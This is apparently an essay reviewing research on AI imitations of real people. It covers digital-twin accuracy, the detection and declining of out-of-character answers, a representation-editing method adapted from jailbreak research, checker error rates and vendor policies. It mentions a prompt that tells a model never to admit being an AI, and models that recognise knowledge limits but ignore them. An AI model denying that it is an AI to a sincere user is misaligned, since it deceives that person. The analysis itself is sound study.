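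The twins were worse at predicting how people would behave in games. When predicting how people would divide money or whether they would cooperate, the twins with interviews and surveys did no better than guessing the average for everyone. What people say about themselves in two hours evidently reveals little about how they share money with a stranger. An imitation of a dead grandfather may therefore be more reliable about his religion than about whether he would have lent his grandson the deposit on a flat.

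### New questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They invited Toubia and colleagues' volunteers back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, all registered in advance, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. This test closely resembles how people use imitations, since a reader who talks to an imitation of a dead author usually asks something new.

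| Information in the prompt | Raw accuracy | Correlation across individuals |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None (model only) | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Giving a model 500 of a person's answers improved its accuracy by 1.4 points over giving it no information about the person, and by almost nothing over giving it 14 demographic facts. The answers did help the model distinguish between people, but the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers was only 0.20. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, that means predicting a person's answer correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave similar results, and the best variant reached a correlation of 0.23.

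Peng and colleagues then identified five ways in which the twins distorted people. The twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those the model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins also stereotyped people, giving answers that were closer still to those of twins given only demographic facts. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They also leaned towards certain opinions, trusting other people more than the real participants did and objecting less to hiring algorithms.

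The last distortion is hyper-rationality, where twins show more knowledge and better reasoning than the people they imitate. In the original Twin-2K-500 tests, Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, 54. The researchers wanted to see whether people's guesses drifted towards a number they had just read, but the twins weren't guessing. An imitation of the novelist that gives this figure without hesitation is out of character, because she could not have known it, or at least would have had to look it up.

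These distortions push an imitation towards someone moderate, well informed and agreeable. In another of Toubia and colleagues' questions, about 45% of people refused a vaccine that was risky but less deadly than the disease, while only 4% of the twins did. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found the same pull towards the middle with newer models. The twins' answers were too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones. This is a particular problem for imitations, because average opinions are seldom the reason people ask to talk to an author.

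### Why longer profiles help so little

Adding more data to the profiles may not improve the predictions. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains why. It reanalyses four public datasets, including the two that Toubia, Peng and their colleagues had released.

The researchers first compared the twins with the simple method from the table of five writers, which predicts that each person will give the average of other people's answers. On the Twin-2K-500 questions, the average had an accuracy of 75.6% and the twins 72.7%. Relative accuracy was 93% for the average and 89% for the twins. The average was also more accurate on the other three datasets. A high accuracy score can therefore come almost entirely from knowing how people in general answer. The average isn't a practical substitute for a twin, however, because nobody has surveyed a thousand people on the questions that a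 novelist's readers will ask.

Ahn and colleagues then split each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + person's general tendency + person's particular response to this question + noise

Suppose people rate laboratory-grown meat at 60 out of 100 on average. The novelist generally gives ratings 5 points lower than other people do, her dislike of this product lowers her rating by another 30, and a good lunch on the day of the survey raises it by 3. She therefore answers 28 (60 − 5 − 30 + 3). A twin that has learned her general tendency but not this particular dislike will predict 55, which would be a serious error.

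The Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, so the researchers could estimate the sources of variation between people's answers to the same question. Noise accounted for 39% of it, general tendencies for 6%, and stable responses to particular questions for 55%. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the question-specific responses. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific part, so much of it could be predicted.

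A long profile describes a person in general terms, so it helps with a specific question only if it contains something related. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz and dislikes cilantro more than most people do, two facts that no personality test will uncover together. The results fit this explanation. On ten questions about support for government policies, the twins recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part, presumably because the profiles included people's party and political views. On 29 other questions, they recovered less than 1%.

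Zhang and Ma's predictions of people's answers to a personality test also suggest that relevance matters more than length. A profile limited to the information most closely related to the trait did nearly as well as the full one. Similarly, when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, the twins' accuracy fell by only 2.3 points.

But missing information is probably only part of the explanation. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the same records and explained about 15% of the differences between people, compared with 5% for the twins. The statistical model had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions. Even so, the records contained useful information that the language model did not use.

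Extra training doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the volunteers' earlier answers made the twins' answers to the new studies almost as varied as the people's, but each twin's answers matched those of its own volunteer less well than before. The twins now expressed strong opinions, but many of these were not held by the people they were imitating. If a builder fine-tunes a bland imitation of the novelist until it sounds opinionated, the opinions may not be hers.

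Park and colleagues' twins beat the simplest baseline comfortably, and Ahn and colleagues' did not. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. The General Social Survey covers religion, politics and family, which people discuss when they tell their life stories. The questions held back in Twin-2K-500 are mostly judgement puzzles and shopping decisions. Park and colleagues also used a stronger model, but a newer model doesn't seem to be enough by itself. When Zhang and Ma ran the Twin-2K-500 test on a range of models, some released in 2026, accuracy stayed between 68% and 72%. Most correlations across individuals were below 0.30.

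### Values without a voice

Most of these tests ask about a mixture of habits, choices and opinions. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) focuses on values, which are closer to what people mean by "she would never say that". The study used 480 people's answers to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, migration and ethics. The people came from 12 countries. For each person, 14 copies of a model, each instructed to act as an expert on one subject, turned the answers into short summaries, which together formed the person's profile.

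A model given the full profile agreed with the person's answers to the same questionnaire 90.8% of the time. The measure was lenient, because it counted an answer as correct if it leaned the same way as the person's. The task was also closer to reading comprehension than prediction, because the profile summarised the answers the model had to give.

The researchers then removed one subject at a time, so that the model had to infer someone's views on religion, for example, from their other answers. Agreement fell to 57.4%. This beat an earlier method, which lists the person's answers as plain statements, by 5.3 points. The model did best on subjects where most people agree. It scored 71% on security but only 46% on economic values. It also did better for people in Britain (68%) than in Kenya (49%).

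The fall from 91% to 57% roughly measures how much less accurate a model is when it has to guess a person's views than when those views are on record. Deleting demographic facts from the profiles lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points when the profile covered the topic, but by 2.6 points when it did not. The model relies more on demographics when the profile doesn't cover the topic.

Wang and colleagues also had simulated people debate for 40 rounds. Two AI judges scored how well each speaker's statements fitted the real person's values and how well the style fitted the person's background. Values scored 92 and 84 out of 100 on the two topics, but style scored only 50 and 47. The researchers call this a "value-voice" gap and say the simulated people tended to lapse into standard written prose. The survey contained no samples of anyone's speech, so style could only be scored on whether a speaker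 sounded like someone of that age and background.

Zhang and Ma had better material, because their participants had written their own short texts. In English, a richer profile brought the content of the twins' texts closer to what people wrote, but not the style. The participants mentioned more specific people, places and things, and their texts varied more in length. Fine-tuning on a person's own words tends to bring the style closer but not the content, as the interview experiments by Li and colleagues showed.

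### The philosopher who changed his mind

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, tested whether people who know someone's work could tell an imitation from the original, which survey scores don't measure. They imitated Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind who was then still alive. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles, then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. The model answered each question four times, and the researchers used all four answers rather than choosing the best.

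The researchers then asked people to pick out Dennett's own answer from the five. Twenty-five experts on his work were right 51% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

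One of those two questions was whether anyone could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven experts chose an answer generated by the model, according to which some existing robots already have them. Only five chose Dennett's real answer, in which he denied that today's smart machines have beliefs and recommended having a baby instead. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, argues that the experts had good reason to get it wrong. For most of his career, Dennett was famous for holding that a thing has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is a good way to predict what it does, and he explicitly included chess computers. He became much more sceptical about AI late in life, but his sceptical writings are a small part of his work.

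A fidelity rule based on Dennett's collected works might well have blocked the answer he actually gave, because it contradicted decades of his published writing, and allowed one he no longer accepted. Giving more weight to recent writing would help. Schwitzgebel agreed when a reader of his blog suggested this, but warned that relying too heavily on a small set of texts can produce strange or unstable results. Telling the model the date may not be enough. Zhang and Ma added dates and news events to the prompts of twins that were predicting answers from the Covid-19 pandemic, and accuracy hardly changed.

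GPT-3 is very old by 2026 standards, and a current model would probably imitate Dennett better. But the mistake on the robot question came from the balance of his published work, so a better model trained on the same texts could easily repeat it. The researchers discovered the mistake only because they could ask Dennett himself.

Politicians' public votes offer another way to check predictions. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) uses personas to simulate how members vote. Because members usually vote with their political group, a prediction based only on the group can look accurate, just as predicting the average answer can in a survey. A better test of whether a model can predict an individual's views is how well it predicts the votes in which a member votes against the group.

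### What a fidelity rule can use

When the novelist's record covers a question, a system has little need to predict her answer. People's earlier answers recovered 58% of the question-specific differences and the twins only 10%, so her own earlier statement is a far better guide than a twin's estimate. The best way to catch an imitation that praises advertising is to look up what she said about advertising.

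Not every recorded remark shows that a person would never say the opposite. Park and colleagues' participants chose a different option for about one question in five when asked again two weeks later. If the novelist mentioned once in an interview that she rather liked goats, an imitation of her could still plausibly find them tiresome. Forty years of essays against advertising are a much stronger reason to block an answer that defends advertising, unless she later recanted.

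When the record doesn't cover a question, the tests show how serious the threshold problem from the laboratory-grown meat example is. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a predictor with a correlation of 0.20 should give a 40% chance to the answer it predicts the novelist would reject, so a 5% threshold would never block that answer. A system that did block it would be wrong 40% of the time.

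A person's writing can be more relevant to some topics they never discussed than to others. The novelist never discussed drones, but she wrote essays on farm machinery, so a prediction of her views on drones might be as accurate as Park and colleagues' better results. Her essays provide much less evidence about whether she would have believed in ghosts. Measuring how relevant the record is to each question would better indicate when to trust a model's predictions than a single accuracy score would.

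A famous author leaves more material than a private person, but it improves predictions only on the subjects it covers. A grandfather's letters may support good predictions about his garden and his brothers. On everything else, the model can rely only on what is typical of men of his age and country, and its guesses will probably be worse if he was poor or left school early. If he is still alive, the builder can ask him the questions that his grandchildren are likely to raise. An hour of this may well improve the imitation more than another box of letters about something else.

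## How a system detects an out-of-character answer and declines it

Suppose a reader asks the imitation of the novelist, "When you advertised your eggs on the radio, did it bring in customers?" She wrote against advertising for forty years, and nothing in the record suggests that she ever bought radio time. A model that doesn't check the question's premise will make up an answer about the customers.

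A system can prevent an out-of-character answer at several points. It can filter the question by topic and compare it with the person's record. It can then have the model draft an answer, check the draft, and choose what to send to the reader. Each step can fail, so a builder needs to know which errors each one lets through.

### Filtering by topic

A topic filter sorts questions by subject and blocks those on a forbidden list. It takes little compute because it runs before the model writes anything. Licensed avatars can have similar limits, such as the "content governors" on Stan Lee's avatar. But the egg question looks like an ordinary question about farming, so a topic filter lets it through. A filter that blocked every mention of advertising would catch it, but it would also block every question about why she hated advertising, which she would have answered at length.

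Kuaishou GameMind Lab's *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of refusal in small models that play characters in games. The lab tested whether the characters turned down sexual and political requests, and whether they stayed in role when users tried to trick them out of it. Training raised one model's score on political requests from 82 to 97 out of 100, and its score for resisting tricks from 42 to 79. However, a model that refused everything would get full marks on the political and sexual tests, and the lab did not measure how often its characters turn down harmless questions.

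Bans on politics and sex also apply to every character, so they belong in the general policy. They can make an imitation less faithful. For example, an imitation of a dead senator that refused all political questions would be out of character in most of its conversations.

### Questions that conflict with the person

The system then compares the question with what is known about the person. In the simplest design, the model does this itself, using a prompt that contains a profile of the person and an instruction to decline whatever doesn't fit.

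Liu and colleagues used RoleRef, the dataset that contains the trick questions for Gandalf, to measure how well this works. It has about 33,000 questions that a character should turn down or correct, and about 12,000 ordinary questions as a control. GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers from Wikipedia profiles and summaries of the novels. The researchers checked 100 of the reference answers by hand and found that 93 did what they should.

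| Type of question | Example for Gandalf | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Something in the story that he knows about | 1.98 | 1.87 |
| About another story's world | Who murdered Harry Potter's parents? | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| Contradicts his profile | How can I become as omnipotent as you? | 1.81 | 1.61 |
| False premise | How did your invisibility spells get you past the Black Riders? | 1.49 | 1.08 |
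| About a scene he missed | Were you there when Goldberry said goodbye to Frodo? | 1.38 | 0.88 |

Each score is an average of nine ratings on a scale from 0 to 2, so it is not a refusal rate. Seven of the ratings cover qualities such as style, personality and factual accuracy. Only two cover whether the model noticed the problem and whether it declined. A model that got zero on those two and full marks on the rest would still average 1.56. GPT-4o's 1.38 on missed scenes is therefore a poor result, but we can't tell from it how often the model went wrong.

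Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the relevant information is. Gandalf's profile is in the prompt, so the model can compare it directly with a question about Harry Potter. To determine whether Gandalf saw Goldberry say goodbye, the model has to rely on what it learned about the novel in training. The egg question has a false premise, and models handle such questions badly. The same models would have little trouble if a reader asked the novelist about Hogwarts.

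The researchers also tested whether the models detected these conflicts internally and answered anyway. They trained probes to tell conflicting questions from ordinary ones using only the numbers inside the network. The probes did well on questions about other stories and on contradictions of the profile, but worse on false premises and missed scenes. In a plot of the same numbers, questions about other stories formed a separate cluster, in what the researchers call a rejection region. Most false-premise and missed-scene questions lay among the ordinary ones. In many of these cases, the model apparently had no internal signal of a conflict. The evidence is weaker for missed scenes, because the probes' training data included none.

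A second test of false premises used the nine characters from Character-LLM, most of them real people. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, took 495 true statements about the characters' lives and altered each in two ways. One version contained a wrong detail the character could correct, and the other mentioned something the character could never have heard of. None of the 21 models they tested scored above 65%. GPT-4o corrected 44% of the wrong details and questioned or refused 52% of the impossible ones. The researchers think wrong details are hard to spot because a slightly altered memory looks so much like the real one to the model. For example, "You advertised your eggs on the radio" is close to "You sold your eggs in the village".

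Models can also recognise a limit and then ignore it. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with two questions about each limit, in separate conversations. For example, a model playing Shakespeare had to say in one conversation whether he knew Beth Harmon, the chess player in *The Queen's Gambit*, and in the other who taught her chess, choosing from four names and the option "I cannot answer that question". GPT-5.5 recognised 87% of the limits but respected only 45%. Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised 94% and respected 64%. GPT-5.5 seldom made this mistake with modern inventions such as smartphones, but made it in 88% of the cases about particular people and characters.

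The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the problem, because it shows the model the correct name. Even so, the gap suggests an easy improvement. The system can check in a separate step whether the person could have known something, then act on the result, instead of relying on the model to stay within that person's knowledge while imitating them.

### Controlling what the model reads

Retrieval gives the model passages to compare the question with, such as the novelist's essays against advertising. But it can also return material the person should not use.

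Ahn and colleagues demonstrated this with characters fixed at one point in a story. Their prompt told GPT-4 Turbo not to mention later events, but it correctly handled only 46.5% of questions about the character's future. When they added passages retrieved from the whole series, the figure fell to 33.5%. Restricting the search to earlier passages raised the figure only to 50%. An imitation of the novelist as she was in 1975 could fail the same way if the search returned her later regrets about hedges.

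A separate reasoning step worked much better. Before the character answered, the same model identified the book and chapter the question was about. If the scene came after the character's point in the story, the system added a note to the prompt saying so. Another check added a note if the character had been absent from the scene. GPT-4o then handled 94.5% of questions about later scenes correctly, up from 46%.

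The notes lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 90% to 83% on questions about scenes the character had witnessed, because the checks sometimes labelled a scene wrongly. The characters' personality ratings also fell slightly, since a character who keeps saying it doesn't know has less chance to show personality.

The bad neighbour is a different problem, because the novelist knew his name but kept it from strangers. If the letter to her sister is in the prompt, the model has to read the name without revealing it. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested a similar ability in 480 scenes where a character misses something. In one, the prompt includes what two mechanics say in Spanish and states that the character doesn't speak the language. A companion then asks what the mechanics said.

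To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang gave each scene a second version with a different secret. The score is the percentage of replies that reveal the real secret minus the percentage that mention the other version's secret, and 0 would mean no leak. Eleven open-weight models averaged 67 points for speech in an unknown language and 72 for speech out of earshot. When asked out of character, most of these models could correctly say that the character had not understood or heard the speech.

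Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely leaked the secret, but this sometimes depended on incidental details. Changing the prompt's wording and layout raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leakage from 0 to 21 points. The dependable solution was to leave out the secret and give the models only what the character could observe. The leak then stopped, and the models could still report everything the character was free to tell.

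For the novelist, this means choosing passages according to who is asking. The system can use the letter with her sister and leave it out for a stranger, rather than deleting it for everyone. But somebody has to decide who may hear the contents of each letter, and the system has to identify the user.

*Staying In Character* (2026) applies a similar restriction to characters from eight novels, limiting the search to memories and facts that the character could have by that point in the plot. Its test mixes 2,442 questions that the character can answer with 1,944 that it should refuse, so it penalises both leaks and needless refusals. Questions about novels are fairly easy to label this way because the text shows who was present. An archive of letters shows who received each one, but not who else the writer would have told.

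### Pushing the model towards refusal

Liu and colleagues also tried to make models refuse more reliably by changing the numbers inside the network as it reads a question. They adopted the method, called *representation editing*, from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. It needs no further training and works as follows:

1. Give the model pairs of questions, one that conflicts with the character and one that doesn't. At each layer of the network, subtract the numbers for the ordinary question from those for the conflicting one.
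2. Average these differences over all the pairs. The result is a direction that leads from answering towards refusing.
3. Set to zero any dimension that varies too much from pair to pair, since it probably reflects something other than the conflict.
4. When a new question arrives, measure how closely its numbers point in this direction. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, add a multiple of the direction to them.

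In symbols, let h be the model's numbers at one layer and d the average difference over N pairs. Let d′ be the same direction after the third step, θ the similarity threshold and λ the strength of the push:

d = (1/N) × Σ (h for the conflicting question − h for the ordinary question)

If similarity(h, d′) > θ, replace h with h + λd′.

This example uses three numbers, though a real layer has thousands. One pair of questions differs by (2, 4, 0) and another by (2, −3, 1), so the average is (2, 0.5, 0.5). The middle number changes from 4 to −3 between the pairs, so the method sets it to zero, leaving (2, 0, 0.5). If a new question has the numbers (1, 1, 0), its similarity to this direction is about 0.69, where 1 means the same direction. With θ and λ both at 0.5, the method adds (1, 0, 0.25), and the model continues from (2, 1, 0.25), where it is more likely to refuse.

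Liu and colleagues compared editing with two kinds of training on RoleRef's examples: full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, and LoRA, which trains a small add-on. The table gives averages for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Method | Ordinary | Another story's world | Contradicts profile | False premise | Missed scene | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
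| Prompt only | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 1.44 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.75 | 1.97 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| LoRA | 1.72 | 1.95 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.52 |
| Editing | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.54 |

Both kinds of training made models better at handling conflicts but worse at answering ordinary questions. Editing left ordinary answers almost unchanged, which is its main advantage.

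Editing had no overall lead in human ratings. Five fans of the novels scored answers from one of the models, Llama 3 8B, and editing and full fine-tuning tied at 1.57, compared with 1.53 for the prompt alone. On questions about missed scenes, editing and the prompt alone both scored 1.02, while fine-tuning scored 1.14. This is probably because editing pushes the model only when its internal representation of a question resembles those of the conflicting questions, and most questions about missed scenes don't meet that condition.

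Editing would be awkward to apply to the novelist. The builder needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent out their models usually don't give. Somebody also has to write the pairs of questions. "Why did you love advertising?" and "Why did you hate advertising?" differ by one word, and only someone who knows her work can say which one conflicts with it. For questions about other people's stories, the average of many pairs points towards refusal, but nobody has shown that it would for pairs like these.

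### Checking the draft

If the earlier steps fail, the model may write, "Oh yes, a dozen families drove over that first Saturday." The system can still stop this answer by having a second model check it.

*ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role-play in simulated stories, uses a prompt of this kind. The checking model receives the question, the answer and short statements about the character, and has to list every violation. An answer is in violation if it contradicts a statement, reveals something the character can't know, or fails to show something the character should know. The checker should flag the dozen families if the novelist's list includes "She refused all her life to advertise", but it will pass any opinion about bees if nothing on the list concerns them.

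Under the same prompt, speaking as an AI is a violation. That rule makes sense in a story, but in an imitation of a real person it would stop the model from stepping out of character to say that the record contains no answer. A builder who borrows a checker from role-play research would need to remove this rule.

A checker also needs evidence to check against. Ahn and colleagues compared judges on 300 answers that people had marked. Judges given a note of what the character knew at that point matched the human marks much more often than judges that relied on their own memory of the novels, even though these were some of the most famous novels in the world. A checking model will remember far less about a minor novelist or somebody's grandfather, so the system has to supply the relevant passages.

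Another approach limits how much the model draws on what it learned in training. *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (Sadeq, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposed RoleFact, which controls this with a confidence threshold set in advance. RoleFact improved the factual precision of answers to adversarial questions by 18% and reduced errors about time by 44%. Such a threshold suits facts better than opinions, because models lean towards moderate, widely held views, and a model may be quite confident of an opinion that the novelist despised.

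Long answers need checking sentence by sentence, and Shin and colleagues tested whether a model can do this reliably for personality. GPT-4o scored the sentences, and six people ranked 250 pairs of them by how strongly each sentence expressed a trait. GPT-4o's scores agreed well with the human rankings, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.76.

The method also showed that when GPT-4o played a disagreeable person, 81% of its sentences fitted the part in an interview about personality, but only 47% did in social media posts. A builder who tests the novelist's imitation by interviewing it about itself may therefore overestimate how well it stays in character.

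Checking each sentence separately can cause mistakes because a sentence's meaning may depend on its context. "Advertising is the farmer's best friend" is out of character for the novelist unless the next sentence is "That is what the salesman told me." Longer answers also have more chances of a false alarm. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of good sentences, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 14% of good answers that are 15 sentences long. To flag only 10% of those answers, it can wrongly flag only 0.7% of good sentences.

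### Choosing the reply

When a check flags a draft, the system often doesn't need to refuse. If the draft contradicts one of the person's essays, the system can give the model that essay and have it write a new answer.

When a question rests on a false premise, the best reply is usually a correction. Under Liu and colleagues' scoring rules, a reply earns one point for recognising that something in the question is wrong and two for also correcting it. The novelist's imitation might say, "I never had a good word for advertising, so I can't think who told you that." Her essays support that claim, but they don't support "I never advertised in my life", because she may have paid for a notice in the parish magazine at twenty.

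Replies that decline can also be out of character. In an example from Zhang, Nie and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was playing Isaac Newton when it was asked about Marie Curie. It said she was not a scientist of his time, but then mentioned her work in chemistry. The real Newton could not have known either fact. One of Zhang's characters complained of not understanding a word the speakers said, then repeated part of what they said. A system should therefore check the new reply the same way it checked the old one. If the new reply also fails, stepping out of character is safer than a third attempt, because saying plainly that the record has no answer adds no new claim about what the novelist thought.

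The reason for the flag should also affect how the system responds. If the answer contradicts the record, the system should correct it or write a new draft. If the answer involves a private matter, the system should reply without hinting at a secret. When the record doesn't cover the subject, the system can offer a labelled guess or step out of character. A checker that returns only "pass" or "fail" doesn't give the system enough information to choose between these responses, so it should also return the claim that failed and the passage it failed against.

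### Fictional knowledge and real values

Most of this evidence comes from fiction. RoleRef, TimeChara, RoleFact and *Staying In Character* all use fictional characters, and the KuaiRP models play characters in games. Researchers choose novels partly because a judge can mark a reply right or wrong by checking it against the text, for example on whether Gandalf was present at a scene.

No record of a real person's life is complete. If the record doesn't mention a radio advertisement, there probably wasn't one, but it's also possible that nobody kept evidence of it. A checker that treats every unrecorded event as false will block true statements about ordinary life, but it will let invented memories through if it treats those events as possible.

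The tests also mainly cover knowledge. Half of CHARM's 40 characters are real people, including Queen Victoria and Steve Jobs, but the questions cover only what the characters could have heard of. Han and colleagues also left out anyone associated with politically sensitive matters, which excludes many of the people whose opinions are most likely to cause disputes.

The closest thing to a test of values is a small part of the Newton study, a set of 70 statements about the characters' feelings and attitudes. Zhang and colleagues altered these in the same two ways as the study's other statements. GPT-4o corrected 51% of the statements that contained a wrong detail. It objected to only 24% of those that mentioned something the character could never have heard of, compared with 55% for the same kind of statement about events. The figures are rough because there were so few statements, but they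 suggest that a model is easily led to express feelings about things its character never encountered.

Values are also harder to write down as rules. If the rule is "She opposed advertising", two people who knew her well might disagree about whether it covers a hand-painted "Eggs" sign at the farm gate. A checker can't be more accurate than the judgements its builder uses to define an error.

### What errors cost

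The figures here are assumptions, because no study has measured how well a checker detects opinions that a real person would reject. Suppose the imitation of the novelist drafts 1,000 answers, and 50 are out of character. A checker catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It stops 40 bad answers and misses 10. It also blocks 95 good ones, so only 40 of its 135 refusals, or about 30%, are correct.

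Good answers outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate on the good ones produces many false alarms. In a conversation of 20 answers, a reader would see about two needless refusals. This surprises many people because a checker that is right 80 or 90% of the time sounds reliable.

The builder can move the threshold. A checker that flags only clear cases will miss more bad answers and block fewer good ones. The error rates in this table are illustrative:

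| Checker flags | Bad answers caught | Good answers flagged | Bad stopped (of 50) | Good blocked (of 950) | Refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only clear cases | 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| Likely cases | 80% | 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Anything doubtful | 90% | 30% | 45 | 285 | 14% |

Each step towards caution blocks more good answers for each bad one it stops. Flagging likely cases as well as clear ones stops 10 more bad answers and blocks 76 more good ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 7.6 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Flagging anything doubtful stops another 5 and blocks another 190, so a bad answer would have to be at least 38 times as harmful.

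An invented opinion about bees probably meets neither standard, but an invented endorsement of a political party might meet both, so a builder could reasonably set a cautious threshold for endorsements and a relaxed one for gardening. The purpose of the imitation also matters. Kuaishou GameMind Lab observes that in role-play for entertainment, being interesting often matters more than being accurate, so needless refusals do more harm there.

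The share of answers that are out of character matters just as much as the threshold. If b is that share, c the proportion of bad answers that the checker catches and f the proportion of good answers that it wrongly flags, then:

share of refusals that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

With c at 80% and f at 10%, the results are:

| Answers out of character | Bad stopped (of 1,000 answers) | Good blocked (of 1,000 answers) | Refusals that are right |
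|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

An overall rate of 5% is plausible, perhaps even low, since even Li and colleagues' best imitations contradicted known facts about the person in 6 to 12% of their answers. But the rate varies greatly between conversations. It may be 1% when a reader asks about lambing and 50% when somebody tries to make the novelist praise a brand of fertiliser, so the same flag is almost certainly a mistake in the first conversation and almost certainly correct in the second. Better methods of building imitations also reduce the rate, so a larger share of the checker's refusals will be wrong.

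A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If another checker with the same accuracy examines the 135 flagged answers, and its errors are independent of the first one's, it will confirm 32 of the 40 bad answers and about 10 of the 95 good ones. About 77% of the refusals are then right, but 18 of the original 50 bad answers get through. Two copies of the same model reading the same passages tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller with them. A person who knew the novelist would be a more independent second checker, but could only check answers that can wait.

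The system can also reduce the harm of each false alarm by labeling the answer instead of refusing to give it. Readers would then see the 95 good answers with a note that the record contains little support for them, which is a minor annoyance. They would also see the 40 bad answers, and how much harm those do would depend on whether readers pay attention to the note.

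## Where general rules and faithfulness pull apart

A builder can set how cautious a fidelity checker is, but cannot turn off the model supplier's general policy. That policy sometimes allows things the imitated person would never have said and forbids things they said every day.

### What companies' rules cover

Character.AI lets users create chatbots and talk to them. It prohibits users from impersonating public figures or private individuals, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Read literally, this rule forbids any imitation of the novelist, however accurate.

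OpenAI lets businesses give its models custom personas but prohibits impersonation of real people and organisations. ConductAtlas notes that the policy doesn't fully specify the difference between a persona and impersonation, so somebody has to judge each case. Under the same policy, an AI system should not deny being an AI when a user sincerely asks.

If a lonely reader sincerely asks the novelist's imitation, "Is it really you?", the imitation has to say no, even though the real novelist would have said yes. The general policy rightly requires this out-of-character answer, because staying in character would deceive someone who wants to know the truth. A builder who tells a model never to mention that it is an AI, as in the Darwin prompt, makes it likely to break this rule.

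The rule prevents deception about what is speaking, and a chatbot can obey it without knowing anything about the novelist it imitates. A chatbot that calls itself "AI novelist" and admits to being a machine can still praise a brand of fertiliser in her name. No reader will mistake it for her, but some may be misled about what she thought.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. The last column shows how the ranking applies to the novelist.

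| Level | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, and nobody can override it | No help with making a chemical weapon |
| System | OpenAI | Stricter limits for younger readers |
| Developer | The company that builds the imitation | "Decline questions about how to vote" |
| User | The reader | "Answer as you would have in 1975" |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can override | No swearing, unless the role calls for it |

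OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this ranking essentially unchanged.

The company that builds the imitation can instruct the model not to say anything the person would never say. Because the company's instructions outrank the user's, a user shouldn't be able to override that rule. OpenAI leaves most such choices to developers, trusting that those who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors.

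Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says the new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. But the model is supposed to be faithful to the people who direct it, which includes a reader who wants a tractor slogan in the novelist's voice but not the novelist herself. She has a better claim under care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, though that wording gives a model little guidance about a dead author's opinions.

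Mowshowitz quotes a passage that comes close to the idea behind a fidelity rule. OpenAI wants its model to consider what a user might decide after more thought, but not to treat that prediction as the user's decision. An imitation that answers a new question in the novelist's name similarly presents a prediction of her opinion as her own statement. Extending the passage's protection to the people a model imitates, as well as users, would be a fairly small change, and it would favour labelled guesses over plain answers.

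Anthropic relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Under such a constitution, whether a model writes the tractor slogan presumably depends more on its judgement of the situation than on a particular clause.

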